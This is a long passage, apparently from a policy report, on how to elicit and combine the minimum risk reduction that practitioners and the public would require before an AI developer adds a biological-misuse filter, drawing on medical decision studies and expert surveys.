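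Several panel members raised the fair question of whether experts can answer for other people. Zeng and colleagues report that later surveys of the public about colonoscopy, and of patients about a treatment for inflamed blood vessels, produced minimums consistent with the panels' estimates. This is only mildly reassuring, because the agreement covers only respondents whose choice depended on the size of the benefit, while others accepted or refused the treatment at every size. In a companion study of how panels used the surveys, Zeng, Li and colleagues found that most members thought the surveys were easy to follow and helped them weigh benefits against burdens.

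If good estimates of a measure's effects already exist, a panel can skip the search for a minimum and judge those effects directly. For the blood vessel treatment, members read in the survey that in patients with the mildest kidney damage it would reduce kidney failure from 50 to 46 per 1,000 and increase serious infections from 100 to 127. Most members thought that the majority of these patients would decline it, but that the majority of patients with worse kidney damage, who stood to gain more, would accept. A developer could ask about a finished filter in the same way, but would have to ask again whenever the estimates changed.

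### Discrete choice experiments and open questions

In a discrete choice experiment, nobody has to name a minimum or follow a series of shrinking offers. Respondents choose between packages. One filter might prevent 2 incidents in 1,000 years and refuse 5 legitimate requests in 1,000, while another prevents 4 and refuses 20, and the respondent can also choose no filter. After many such choices, a statistical model estimates how much each feature counts. With money left out for simplicity, the model might give each filter a score

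V = 0.5r − 0.2f − 0.6d

where r is the reduction in incidents per 1,000 years, f is the number of legitimate requests refused per 1,000, and d is the delay in months. Having no filter scores zero. In the usual model, the probability that a respondent prefers a filter to no filter is

1 / (1 + e^(−V))

so half of the respondents would choose a filter that scores zero, and more would choose one with a higher score.

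The minimum is the value of r that brings the score up to zero. With these invented weights, a filter that refuses 5 requests in 1,000 and causes no delay must prevent (0.2 × 5) / 0.5 = 2 incidents in 1,000 years. Adding a month's delay raises that to 3.2. A benefit-harm trade-off interview would need new questions for each version of the filter, but one choice experiment covers them all. Respondents also have a harder time steering the experiment's result, because they can't easily see what minimum their choices imply.

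However, the experiment needs many choices from many people, and a developer may have only a few dozen suitable experts. The result usually describes the group and gives little information about any one person's minimum. The result also depends on the form of the model. The model above assumes that preventing a tenth incident is worth as much as preventing the first, and that a second month of delay is no worse than the first. Researchers can relax these assumptions, but then they need even more choices.

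The method that takes the least effort is to ask practitioners an open question, such as "What is the smallest risk reduction for which you would add this filter?" *Ursodeoxycholic acid in intrahepatic cholestasis of pregnancy* describes two surveys that used a similar approach for a condition that causes severe itching. Researchers asked women what proportion of patients would have to go from sleepless nights to sleeping through the night before they would consider taking a drug, and asked clinicians the same about prescribing it.

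People often find such questions hard. *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation* asked how many patients would have to receive a smaller health gain for it to be as good as a larger gain for 100 people. Respondents struggled to give a number directly, so the researchers led them to one through a series of choices. The shoulder study combined the two approaches by letting people name a figure and then testing lower ones, but this procedure would not have corrected a first figure that was too low.

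The benefit-harm trade-off method is probably the best place to start for an AI measure because it works with small groups, finds the smallest reduction each person would accept, and makes respondents consider the burdens. A choice experiment makes more sense when a developer is still designing the filter and could accept weaker protection in exchange for fewer refusals.

### How the questions affect the answers

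The first offer can influence the final answer. *Influenced from the start* (Augestad, Stavem and colleagues, 2016) tested this with a time trade-off, in which people decide how many years in full health are as good as ten years in a described state of poor health. In the main experiment, 484 Norwegians answered online, each randomly assigned one of 11 first offers, from 0 to 10 years in full health. Each extra year in the first offer raised the average answer by about 0.2 years, so average answers were 1.9 years higher with the highest first offer than with the lowest. That difference excludes respondents whose answers suggested they had misunderstood the task, and it was 3.7 years when everyone was included.

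The starting point had little effect on how people ranked the eight health states. If the same is true of safety measures, a survey that starts every respondent at the same point could show that they require a larger risk reduction from a delay than from a filter, even if both minimums are too high. But a developer needs to know the size of the minimum as well as the ranking. If first offers for the filter influenced answers as much as starting points did for the health states, starting at a reduction of 9 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 1,000 would raise the average minimum by about 1.5 in 1,000.

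Alternating between high and low offers, known as ping-pong, may help, but the procedure can still influence the answers. Augestad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ping-pong, a steady descent and a steady ascent all led to different values. *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol*, a plan for a study of how people value health gains at different ages, describes random starting points as a common way to address this bias and test for it. Each person's answer may still be biased, but random starts keep the bias from pushing everyone in the same direction and let researchers estimate its size.

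Sliders have a similar problem. In *New findings from the time trade-off for income approach*, a study of what people would give up for better health, respondents tended to choose the top of the slider's range. The researchers suggest that some may have treated the task as bargaining and held out for a better deal. A practitioner could likewise name a high minimum in the hope that the filter team will build a better filter.

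The wording matters as well as the order. In the physician survey described earlier, more doctors wanted the drug when they heard a relative figure, but the wording also switched from dying to surviving, which can itself affect answers. In the standard example, cited in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, people accept a treatment more readily when they hear that 90 percent survive than when they hear that 10 percent die. A developer could separate the two effects by randomly assigning respondents to versions of the question that change only one thing at a time.

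Even when relative wording does not sway people, it can leave their answers ambiguous. Participants in the shoulder study answered in percentages, which the researchers converted to points on a 100-point scale of shoulder function. An extra 40 percent came to 32 points for someone with severe symptoms but only 20 points for someone with milder ones. If a practitioner says a filter must remove "40 percent of the risk", the answer is ambiguous in the same way unless the question states a baseline. The safest question gives the risk with and without the filter, the difference between them and the percentage removed.

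### A questionnaire for the biology filter

The following questionnaire is an illustration. Its figures are invented, and nobody has tested it.

1. *The decision.* A developer is considering a filter that stops its chatbot from helping people make biological weapons. Answer as if you were responsible for everyone the decision affects, including the developer, its users and the public.
2. *The harm.* Someone uses the chatbot's help to release a pathogen, which kills about 500 people and does $5 billion of other damage.
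3. *The period and the baseline.* Over the next year, the chance of this without the filter is 10 in 1,000, or 1 percent. The chance that it does not happen is 990 in 1,000.
4. *The burdens.* The filter costs $15 million a year to run. Building it delays a new model by one month, and because the model's successor will arrive on schedule, users lose that month for good. The filter also refuses 1 in 200 legitimate questions about biology. That is 250,000 refusals a year, mostly of students, nurses and laboratory staff.
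5. *A check.* In 1,000 years like the next one, how many such incidents would you expect without the filter? (Anyone who does not answer 10 reads the description again.)
6. *The whole risk.* Suppose the filter reduced the chance from 10 in 1,000 to zero. Would you add it? (Anyone who says no has chosen "no reduction would do" and goes to question 9.)
7. *The offers.* Would you add the filter if it reduced the chance from 10 in 1,000 to 9 in 1,000, which is a fall of 1 in 1,000 or a tenth of the risk? (The question then repeats with falls of 9, 2, 7, 3 and 5 in 1,000. A random half of respondents get the order 9, 1, 7, 2, 5, 3 instead.)
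8. *Very small reductions.* If you accepted a fall of 1 in 1,000, is there any reduction too small to justify the filter? (Anyone who says no has chosen "any reduction would do".) Would you add the filter even if it did not reduce the risk at all?
9. *Reasons.* What mattered most in your answers?
10. *Beliefs, on a new page.* Now set aside the figures above. What do you think the real chance of such an incident is over the next year? What share of that risk would a filter like this remove? What are the lowest and highest shares you would find plausible?
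11. *Interests.* Do you work for an AI developer or own shares in one? Would you or your team build, sell or run this filter? Would the delay affect your work or pay?

Someone who accepts risk reductions of 5, 7 and 9 in 1,000 and rejects 1, 2 and 3 has a minimum between 3 and 5. The developer can compare this with the calculated break-even reduction. Suppose, as before, that each refusal costs a user $20, the new model is worth $400 million a year to its users, and a life is valued at $10 million. The filter then costs about $53 million, the incident costs $10 billion, and the break-even reduction is 5.3 in 1,000. The respondent would accept a smaller reduction than that. They may think a month's delay costs users less than $33 million, or that 500 deaths in an attack are worse than the money figure implies, and their reasons in question 9 may show which.

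The survey needs separate options for "any reduction would do" and "no reduction would do" because so many people in the medical studies gave these answers. Without them, respondents who hold these views would have to pick a number they don't mean. Someone might refuse the filter however large the reduction because they think no chatbot should turn away a nurse, which is a value judgment, or because they think determined attackers will get round any filter, which is a belief about whether it works. The second reason conflicts with the instruction in question 6 to assume that the filter works.

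The example uses a 1 percent baseline partly because people find much smaller probabilities hard to compare. A developer that thinks the true figure is one in a million shouldn't put that number into question 3 without changing the rest.

### Why beliefs need their own questions

Some people said they would take lecanemab even if it had no effect, which shows how asking for the smallest acceptable benefit can go wrong. When Tajika and colleagues asked why, 59 of the 96 who gave usable reasons for treating a family member said they were betting on a possibility or hope, so they had not really accepted the premise that the drug did nothing. Others mentioned fear of dementia or a wish to avoid regret, reasons that don't depend on the drug working. The researchers suspect that heavy newspaper coverage had raised expectations.

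Practitioners' answers may also depend on how well they expect the filter to work. An engineer who trusts the filter may accept a stated reduction of 1 in 1,000 because they privately expect 5 in 1,000, while one who distrusts it may reject a stated 5 in 1,000 because they expect only 1. Their answers would then differ even if they agreed on how much protection would justify the filter's refusals. Beliefs about the baseline risk can also distort answers. If the stated baseline is 1 percent, a respondent who thinks the real risk is 10 percent may read every stated reduction as ten times larger than it is.

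Question 10 gives respondents a separate place to state these beliefs and lets the developer check whether the beliefs have affected the minimums. If people who expect more from the filter consistently name lower minimums, some of them are probably answering with the effect they expect rather than the one in the question. If they consistently name higher minimums, they may be treating their forecast as the standard. Neither pattern would prove that respondents made these mistakes, since someone who worries a lot about biological weapons could have studied filters more closely and also be willing to accept more refusals. But either would be a reason to follow up on individual answers.

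Practitioners state their beliefs after responding to the offers, because a forecast they had just written down could become the starting point for their responses. Members of the bowel cancer panel likewise answered the survey before they reviewed the evidence on how many deaths screening prevents.

### Employees' interests

The people who know most about a filter often stand to gain or lose from it. An employee with shares in the developer loses money if a delay lets a competitor get ahead, so they may want a larger reduction before accepting a filter. Someone on the team that would build the filter may accept a smaller one, because the project brings the team staff and money. A researcher who has argued in public for or against strict filters would find it awkward to contradict that position. If employees know that the survey will decide whether the filter is adopted, anyone who wants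 it can answer that any reduction would do.

Guideline panels handle conflicts of interest by separating advice from decisions. *European Association of Endoscopic Surgery Clinical Practice Guideline Protocol* (Huo, Morales Conde and colleagues, 2025), on gallbladder inflammation, lets members with significant conflicts discuss the evidence but not vote or help form the final recommendations. The achalasia protocol treats major contributions to the field as a possible conflict in themselves, and experts who have made them advise without voting.

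An AI developer could have its employees supply the costs and refusal rates in question 4 and let outsiders respond to the offers. The outsiders may not understand how a month's delay affects a product or how often users complain about refusals, so it may be worth surveying both groups and reporting their answers separately. If employees want a reduction of 7 in 1,000 and outsiders want 3, the difference could come from the employees' interests or from what they know.

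To test whether employees' answers depend on whose filter it is, a survey could tell a randomly chosen half that it belongs to their own company and the other half that it belongs to a competitor. Tajika and colleagues made a similar comparison by asking people about treating a family member and about treating someone else. The median smallest benefit people would accept was 15 in 100 in both cases, although the researchers had expected it to be lower for family. Everyone answered the two questions one after the other, which may have made the answers more alike, and the researchers recommend giving each question to a separate group.

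## Combining different answers into one threshold

Suppose ten practitioners have each said how much of the misuse risk the biology filter would have to remove before they would add it. In this invented example, nine name relative reductions of 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30 and 50 percent, and the tenth would refuse the filter even if it removed all of the risk. The developer can only add the filter or leave it out, so it needs a way to combine the ten answers into one minimum.

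All ten respondents heard the same baseline risk, 1 percent a year, so their relative risk reductions are comparable. If they had used their own estimates of the baseline, the developer would have to convert their answers to absolute reductions before combining them.

### Medians and means

The median is the middle answer. With ten people, it is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, which are both 10 percent here. The person who would reject the measure however much it reduced risk goes at the top of the order, and we need no other information about them to find the median.

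The mean can't include that person, because they would refuse even at 100 percent. Without them, the mean is 14.8 percent. Entering their answer as 100 percent would raise it to 23.3 percent. The mean is also sensitive to the largest answers. If the practitioner who said 50 percent had said 90, the mean would rise from 14.8 to 19.2 percent and the median would stay at 10 percent.

The geometric mean of the nine answers (the ninth root of their product) is 8.1 percent. It treats a doubling from 1 to 2 percent the same as a doubling from 25 to 50, which suits answers that differ by a factor of fifty. But it is sensitive to very small answers. If the practitioner who said 1 percent had said 0.1, the mean would fall to 6.3 percent, and a single answer of "any reduction would do", entered as zero, would make it zero.

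Someone who wants to add up everyone's gains and losses has a reason to use an average, but which average depends on why people disagree. If the nine agree on what a fall in risk is worth and differ only in how bad they think the refusals are, the filter's total benefit exceeds its total burden when the reduction is above the ordinary mean, 14.8 percent. If they agree about the refusals and differ in how much they value the fall in risk, the break-even point is the harmonic mean (nine divided by the sum of 1/m, where m is each person's minimum), which is 4.1 percent. The nine minimums are the same in both cases, so a developer that wants to use an average has to ask people for their reasons.

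Ten answers are also very few. If the ten practitioners were a random sample from a much larger group, the range from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest would contain the group's median about 98 percent of the time. Here that range is 2 to 50 percent. A developer that reports "10 percent" without this range will make its panel look far more informative than it was.

### The acceptance curve

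An acceptance curve shows the share of respondents who would adopt a measure at each size of reduction. For a reduction r, it is

A(r) = (number of people whose minimum is r or less) / (number of people who answered)

The ten practitioners produce this curve:

| Share of the risk removed | Practitioners who would add the filter |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 20% | 70% |
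| 30% | 80% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 100% | 90% |

The curve stops at 90 percent because it includes the person who always refuses, so a developer that required everyone to agree could never add any filter.

The curve also shows which improvements would persuade more practitioners to adopt the filter. Increasing its risk reduction from 10 to 19 percent would persuade no one else, but increasing it to 20 percent would persuade one more practitioner.

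The minimum read off the curve depends on how much agreement is required. If half of the practitioners must accept the filter, the minimum is the median answer, 10 percent. If 80 percent must accept it, the minimum is 30 percent. A filter that removes 15 percent of the risk would be adopted only under the first rule, and nothing in the ten answers shows which rule is right.

Requiring 80 percent agreement is cautious only about adding filters. Suppose the filter is already running and the developer will remove it only if 80 percent of practitioners want it gone. At a reduction of 2 percent, eight of the ten would rather not have it, so the developer removes it. At 5 percent, only six would, so the filter stays. The 80 percent requirement therefore sets the minimum reduction at 30 percent if there is no filter yet and at 5 percent if one is already running. A developer that wants more than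 a bare majority should explain why it places the burden of persuasion on one side. That side might be those who want to add a measure that is hard to reverse, or those who want to remove protection from people who had no say.

### Weighting beliefs by accuracy

So far every practitioner has counted equally. Whether some should count for more depends on whether the question is about beliefs or values.

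How much misuse the filter will prevent is a question about beliefs. It has a right answer, even if nobody will know it for years, so it makes sense to give more weight to people whose estimates tend to be right. The best-known way to do this is the classical model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed in 1988. Experts answer both the questions that matter for the decision and a set of calibration questions from the same field (Colson and Cooke 2018, *Expert Elicitation*). The analysts know the answers to the calibration questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value with 90 percent probability.

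If an expert's ranges are right, about one true value in ten should fall outside them. By chance, such an expert would still have three or more out of ten fall outside 7 percent of the time, four or more 1 percent of the time, and five or more 0.2 percent of the time. The expert's accuracy score is a probability of this kind, although the full version also depends on how the true values fall around the middle estimates.

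An expert could score well on accuracy by giving very wide ranges, so the analysts also compute an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. They multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight, but an expert whose accuracy is below a cutoff gets no weight. In practice, narrow ranges can't make up for poor accuracy, because within one study the information scores typically differ by a factor of about three, while the accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude.

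Suppose three experts put the chance that the filter removes at least 10 percent of the risk at 90, 60 and 30 percent. With equal weights, the combined estimate is 60 percent. If the weights are instead 0.7, 0.3 and 0, based on the experts' answers to the calibration questions, the combined estimate is 81 percent.

Colson and Cooke make a good case that credentials are not enough to identify accurate experts. They examined 33 studies with about 320 experts, only 87 of whom had an accuracy score above 0.05, the usual cutoff for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. Asking experts to rate each other doesn't solve the problem. In a review of six panels that Colson and Cooke cite, those ratings matched experience and publication records but not performance.

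Weighting experts unequally may change the stated uncertainty more than the central estimate. In one of the studies, nine experts estimated how much invasive species had damaged the Great Lakes, and two of them received all the weight. The median estimates were similar to those with equal weights, but the 90 percent ranges were on average 34 percent wider with equal weights.

The evidence that weighting beats a simple average is weaker than it looks. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an earlier comparison in which Cooke's weights outscored equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. But the comparison favoured Cooke's weights, because it used Cooke's own scoring formula on the same calibration questions that had determined them. According to *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026), a perfectly calibrated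 expert can also get a very low score because of one anomaly that affects several questions at once. For example, if five of ten questions concerned one unusual AI model, an expert surprised by that model might miss all five. More questions help, but each one takes up the experts' time. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a suggestion that the method probably needs more than ten.

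An AI developer could ask experts what share of a set of harmful test prompts an older filter had blocked, or how many accounts the developer suspended last quarter for asking about pathogens. Such questions would identify people who understand filters, but not necessarily people who can predict what a determined attacker will do after being blocked. Colson and Cooke warn that when an outcome depends heavily on behaviour, there may be no expertise in predicting it.

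The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate", instead builds in discussion. Experts first look into a question and write down private estimates. For a quantity, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the range contains the truth. They then see the group's estimates, discuss why they differ, and make new private estimates. The experts don't have to agree. The discussion is meant to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, such as one expert assuming that the filter comes with a ban on repeat offenders. An analyst can then average the final estimates or apply Cooke's weights to them.

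### Why values need different treatment

Suppose two practitioners agree on the baseline, the harm and the number of refusals, but one would add the filter for a 5 percent reduction in risk and the other would require 30 percent. Calibration questions can't show which of them is right. Someone can be excellent at forecasting how many nurses the filter will turn away without having any special authority on how many such refusals are worth one prevented attack. Colson and Cooke set preferences aside and apply the model only to quantitative estimates. A developer that weighted the ten minimums by accuracy would give extra influence to the values of the better forecasters.

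Weighting all answers equally isn't neutral either, because the result depends on whom the developer invited. Suppose the practitioners who answered 1, 2, 5, 5 and 10 percent are safety testers, and those who answered 10, 20, 30, 50 and "never" work on the product. The testers' median is 5 percent, the product staff's is 30 percent, and the overall median is 10 percent. The overall median would have been 20 percent if the developer had invited twice as many product staff with the same spread of answers, or 5 percent if it had instead invited twice as many testers.

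A developer can put the weights in the open by giving each person a weight w and replacing the share of people in the acceptance curve with the share of weight:

A(r) = (total weight of people whose minimum is r or less) / (total weight of everyone)

Giving testers double weight has the same effect as inviting twice as many. The developer has to state the weights to use the formula, but the formula doesn't help anyone choose them. The weights should depend on whose interests are at stake and how much, and perhaps on whether a group has other ways to protect itself.

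The developer can still correct factual mistakes before it counts anyone's answer. Suppose the practitioner who said 50 percent thought the filter would refuse one question in 20, when the true figure is one in 200. Their answer then doesn't reflect how they value the actual filter, so the developer should give them the right figure and ask again.

### What Delphi rounds can do

A Delphi study surveys experts in several rounds. The experts answer anonymously and explain their reasoning, the organiser shows everyone a summary, and the experts can then revise their answers. It usually ends after a fixed number of rounds or when the answers stop changing. If the experts still disagree, the organiser can combine their last answers with a formula.

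*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) had nine cybersecurity experts estimate the parts of one attack scenario, such as the number of attackers and the chance that an attack succeeds. The experts discussed their differences with a facilitator and then estimated again. Their estimates varied much more for quantities such as the number of attackers than for probabilities, which can't go above 1. The researchers also used language models to simulate experts, and the simulated estimates had less uncertainty than the human ones, especially for more capable AI. The narrower ranges are no reason to trust the simulated estimates more, since they can come from leaving out possibilities.

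The nine experts were estimating facts. A Delphi study could also ask for minimum reductions, but it would be harder to tell whether a changed answer was an improvement. Suppose that in the second round the practitioner who said 50 percent lowers their answer to 20 percent. The median stays at 10 percent, but eight of the ten participants now accept the filter at 20 percent, so the minimum under the 80 percent rule falls from 30 percent to 20 percent. The new answer is better if the practitioner had misread the refusal rate and another participant's comment corrected them. But if they lowered it only because nobody else had gone so high, the group agrees more without having learned anything.

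Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with a manager or a famous researcher, but people still feel pressure when their answer is visibly far from the group's median. They may also move towards the middle because they are tired of being asked to justify their answers. Those who feel most strongly may drop out, which makes the remaining answers more alike.

A developer could ask everyone who changes an answer to explain why. It could also show a random half of the panel only the other participants' reasons, and the other half both the reasons and the numbers. If the answers converge much more in the half that saw the numbers, some of the convergence probably comes from people following the group.

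Sometimes the group remains divided after everyone has understood the facts. Suppose five practitioners would accept a risk reduction of 2 percent and five would accept nothing below 50 percent. The usual median is the midpoint, 26 percent. A filter that removes 26 percent of the risk satisfies the same five people as one that removes 2 percent, so the median isn't a compromise. The developer should report both groups and their reasons. If the people who want 50 percent are worried about delays to urgent medical questions, a faster appeal process may do more to resolve the disagreement than another survey round.

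### Studies of professionals and the people at risk

In *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation*, Devereaux, Anderson and colleagues (2001) interviewed 63 physicians and 61 patients in Nova Scotia about the same trade-off in treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Warfarin and, to a lesser extent, aspirin prevent some of these strokes but can cause serious bleeding. The patients were at high risk of atrial fibrillation but didn't have it, so they had no earlier treatment decision to defend.

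The interviewers said that 12 in 100 untreated patients would have a stroke over two years, and that warfarin would raise the number with severe bleeding from 3 to 5 in 100. They then proposed numbers of strokes prevented, alternating between high and low. On average, the patients wanted warfarin to prevent at least 1.8 strokes per 100 people, and the physicians wanted at least 2.5. The acceptance curves show a larger gap at the low end. If warfarin prevented one stroke per 100 people, 74 percent of patients would take it but only 38 percent of physicians would recommend it. For aspirin, the averages were 1.3 and 1.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

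Patients and physicians differed more about bleeding. If warfarin prevented 8 strokes per 100 people, patients would accept an average of 17.4 extra severe bleeds and physicians 10.3. The patients' true average is probably higher, because the interviewers stopped at 22 extra bleeds and 57 percent of patients accepted that many.

The comparison calls for caution. One person interviewed all the patients and another interviewed all the physicians. None of the patients had had a stroke or a severe bleed, and Tom Fahey, in a commentary published with the study, points out that patients who have bled on warfarin report a lower quality of life. The researchers also excluded people who turned down a drug that lowered both risks, or chose one that only increased bleeding, reasoning that they hadn't understood. That is reasonable, but the lecanemab survey found that some people who accept a useless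 drug have reasons for it.

Professionals sometimes accept a smaller benefit than the public does. Steel (2000), in *Thresholds for taking antihypertensive drugs in different professional and lay groups*, asked people in Britain whether they would take blood-pressure drugs for five years at five levels of benefit, ranging from one life saved per 12 people treated to one per 250. The median hospital consultant would take them if they saved one life in 100, the median general practitioner one in 50, and the median nurse and member of the public one in 33. The public therefore wanted about three times the benefit that consultants did. Professionals also may not be a single group. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of wanting a larger benefit than one life in 50 were 12.5 times higher for nurses than for consultants, but the study had only 149 replies, and the 95 percent confidence interval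 ran from 2.9 to 50.

A newer German survey also found that the public wanted a larger risk reduction. In *Treatment thresholds and minimal clinically important effect sizes of antiosteoporotic medication*, Van der Keylen, Zeschick and colleagues (2022) asked 114 physicians and 140 lay people about a 78-year-old woman with a 32 percent chance of breaking her hip within ten years, and how far a drug would have to lower that risk to justify treatment. The respondents were volunteers recruited through professional or personal networks, so they may not represent either group.

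| Decision | Events prevented per 100 people | Professionals | Patients or public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin (Devereaux and colleagues) | Strokes over 2 years, mean | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Aspirin (Devereaux and colleagues) | Strokes over 2 years, mean | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Blood-pressure drugs (Steel) | Deaths over 5 years, median | Consultants 1, general practitioners 2, nurses 3 | 3 |
| Osteoporosis drugs (van der Keylen and colleagues) | Hip fractures over 10 years, median | 17 | 22 |

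The Canadian patients were at high risk, while the other two studies surveyed the general public, which might explain why the results are opposite. But the studies also differ in country, drug and wording, so they can't show whether this is the reason. Fahey says differences between patients and professionals are hard to predict and vary in direction and size. An AI developer therefore can't survey its practitioners and apply a standard correction to estimate the public's answers.

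A gap between the groups affects the decision only when a measure's effect lies between their minimums. In the warfarin interviews, no physician asked for more than 6 strokes prevented, and warfarin prevents about 8, so the gap over strokes made little difference. The gap did matter for blood pressure treatment, because Steel reports that treating people aged 60 or over prevents about one death for every 50 treated, which is enough for the median general practitioner but not for the median member of the public.

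### Whose minimum should count

Practitioners know better than the public how many legitimate questions the filter blocks, whether engineers could make it more selective, and how a month's delay affects the rest of the work. Someone who has never seen a filter fail may accept a poor one because "a filter against biological weapons" sounds like something every chatbot should have. Experience may also bring professionals' views closer to those of the people they serve. In the Canadian study, physicians who saw more patients with atrial fibrillation would accept more bleeding, as the patients themselves would.

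Experts in a field can still have inaccurate beliefs about a particular measure. The German physicians thought the osteoporosis drug would prevent 12 fractures per 100 patients over ten years, while the reviews that van der Keylen and colleagues cite found at most about one per 100 over three years. The physicians' median minimum, 17, was higher than their own estimate, so taken literally, their answers imply that most of them shouldn't prescribe the drug. The wording of the question may partly explain this. It asked how much they "expect" the drug to do, so their answers may mix forecasts with minimums.

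The public has a claim to a say in the threshold because they bear the harm. If someone releases a pathogen, most of the people who die will never have worked on AI or agreed to the risk. Even practitioners with nothing to gain from the answer have no special knowledge of how much strangers want to avoid dying in an epidemic.

Members of the public also bear many of a safety measure's burdens, but they aren't always the people it protects. A student whose question the filter refuses may want a different minimum from a commuter who would catch the disease. Doctors can often avoid this problem by fitting the decision to the individual patient, and Devereaux and colleagues say doctors should consider that patient's views. A developer can make a few such adjustments, for example by exempting laboratory staff who verify their identity. But it can't let each commuter choose how much misuse to be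 exposed to, so one minimum has to cover everyone.

The Canadian interviews suggest that the public can answer such questions well if given enough help, although some people say otherwise. The interviewers used illustrated flip charts, and the sessions with patients lasted about an hour, including the consent process and a short test of mental ability. A one-line poll question would be much cheaper, but the developer would learn much less from it.

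A developer that surveys both groups should keep their acceptance curves separate at first. Suppose the practitioners' median is 10 percent, the public's is 4 percent, and tests suggest the filter removes 6 percent of the risk. The practitioners may know about a cost that the public has overlooked, such as delays to hospital staff during an outbreak. The developer can describe that cost to the public and ask again. If the public's median rises to 9 percent, the practitioners had a good reason for their answer. If it stays at 4 percent, the disagreement is probably about values, and the practitioners' technical knowledge doesn't give them more right than the public to settle it.

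## What AI experts have been asked so far

In six studies from 2024 to 2026, researchers asked AI experts or specialists in related fields how large a risk is, how much safeguards would reduce it, or whether a measure would work or is desirable. None of them asked how small a reduction would be enough to justify a measure. A developer that wants to know what minimum AI practitioners would set will therefore have to ask them, but it can get some of the other numbers it needs from the existing surveys.

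### How large the risk is

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists who had done well in forecasting tournaments. The median expert estimated a 0.3 percent chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Participants also gave estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a certain level of ability. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Some other abilities raised it by a similar amount, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

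Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. But tests by the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model already did so by April 2025. The experts' reasoning therefore implies a baseline closer to 1.5 percent than to 0.3 percent. A safeguard required to remove at least 0.5 percentage points would have to remove a third of the risk at a baseline of 1.5 percent, and more than the whole risk at 0.3 percent. However, experts who learn that AI passed the test years early might decide that passing it is less dangerous than they had thought.

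Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk. Besides academics, the panel included people who handle AI risk at financial firms and other large companies, and people who work at the UK and Korean AI safety institutes, according to MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. On average, the experts gave a catastrophe at least a 10 percent chance for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming companies and governments carried on as they were. For weapons and cyberattacks,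 the average was 21 percent.

The 21 percent looks much higher than the biology experts' estimate. An annual risk of 1.5 percent adds up to about 7 percent over five years, and 0.3 percent to only 1.5 percent. But the 21 percent also covers cyberattacks and other weapons, and a purely financial loss can count as a catastrophe. So the two estimates could both be right, but a developer couldn't use the 21 percent as the baseline for a filter that only stops biological misuse.

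The broad definition of catastrophe also makes it hard to calculate a break-even reduction, because it covers both a million deaths and a $100 billion financial loss. At $10 million a life, a million deaths amount to a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times as much. The break-even reduction for the same measure would therefore be one hundredth as large for the deadlier catastrophe as for the financial one.

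Such estimates are hard to check. Cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of incident records, but experts on biological risk have to reason about attacks with almost no precedent. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) puts the rate of attempted sophisticated biological attacks in modern times at effectively zero. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, describes calibration against real outcomes as a key unresolved challenge and notes that different groups of human experts disagree.

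Specialists' estimates may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel consisted of AI risk specialists rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts, and that those who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. They cite research in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. Specialists may not be the better forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters predicted the results of a laboratory trial more accurately than biosecurity and virology experts did. A developer that uses too high a baseline will require too small a relative reduction and may adopt measures that aren't worth their burdens.

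The cyber risk models that Murray and colleagues built come closer to what a break-even calculation needs, because they estimate damage in dollars. In simplified form,

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 attackers each try 5 times a year, succeed 2 percent of the time and do $1 million of damage with each success, so the expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attackers and raises their success rate to 3 percent, the expected damage rises to $30 million. A safeguard that halved the number of attackers would then prevent $15 million of damage a year and be worth adding if it cost less than that. But Murray and colleagues advise against using their own exact numbers for decisions yet. They add that AI companies currently test a model's abilities and add safeguards when it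 passes a threshold, which cannot show how much the safeguards reduce the risk.

### How much safeguards would remove

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its participants about the effect of safeguards. In one scenario, AI lets half of all non-experts make living influenza virus. The median expert put the annual risk of a large epidemic at 1.25 percent in that scenario, and at 0.4 percent if governments and companies also adopted a package of safeguards. Under the package, AI companies would have to keep their most capable models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Companies that sell synthetic genetic material would have to screen their customers and orders.

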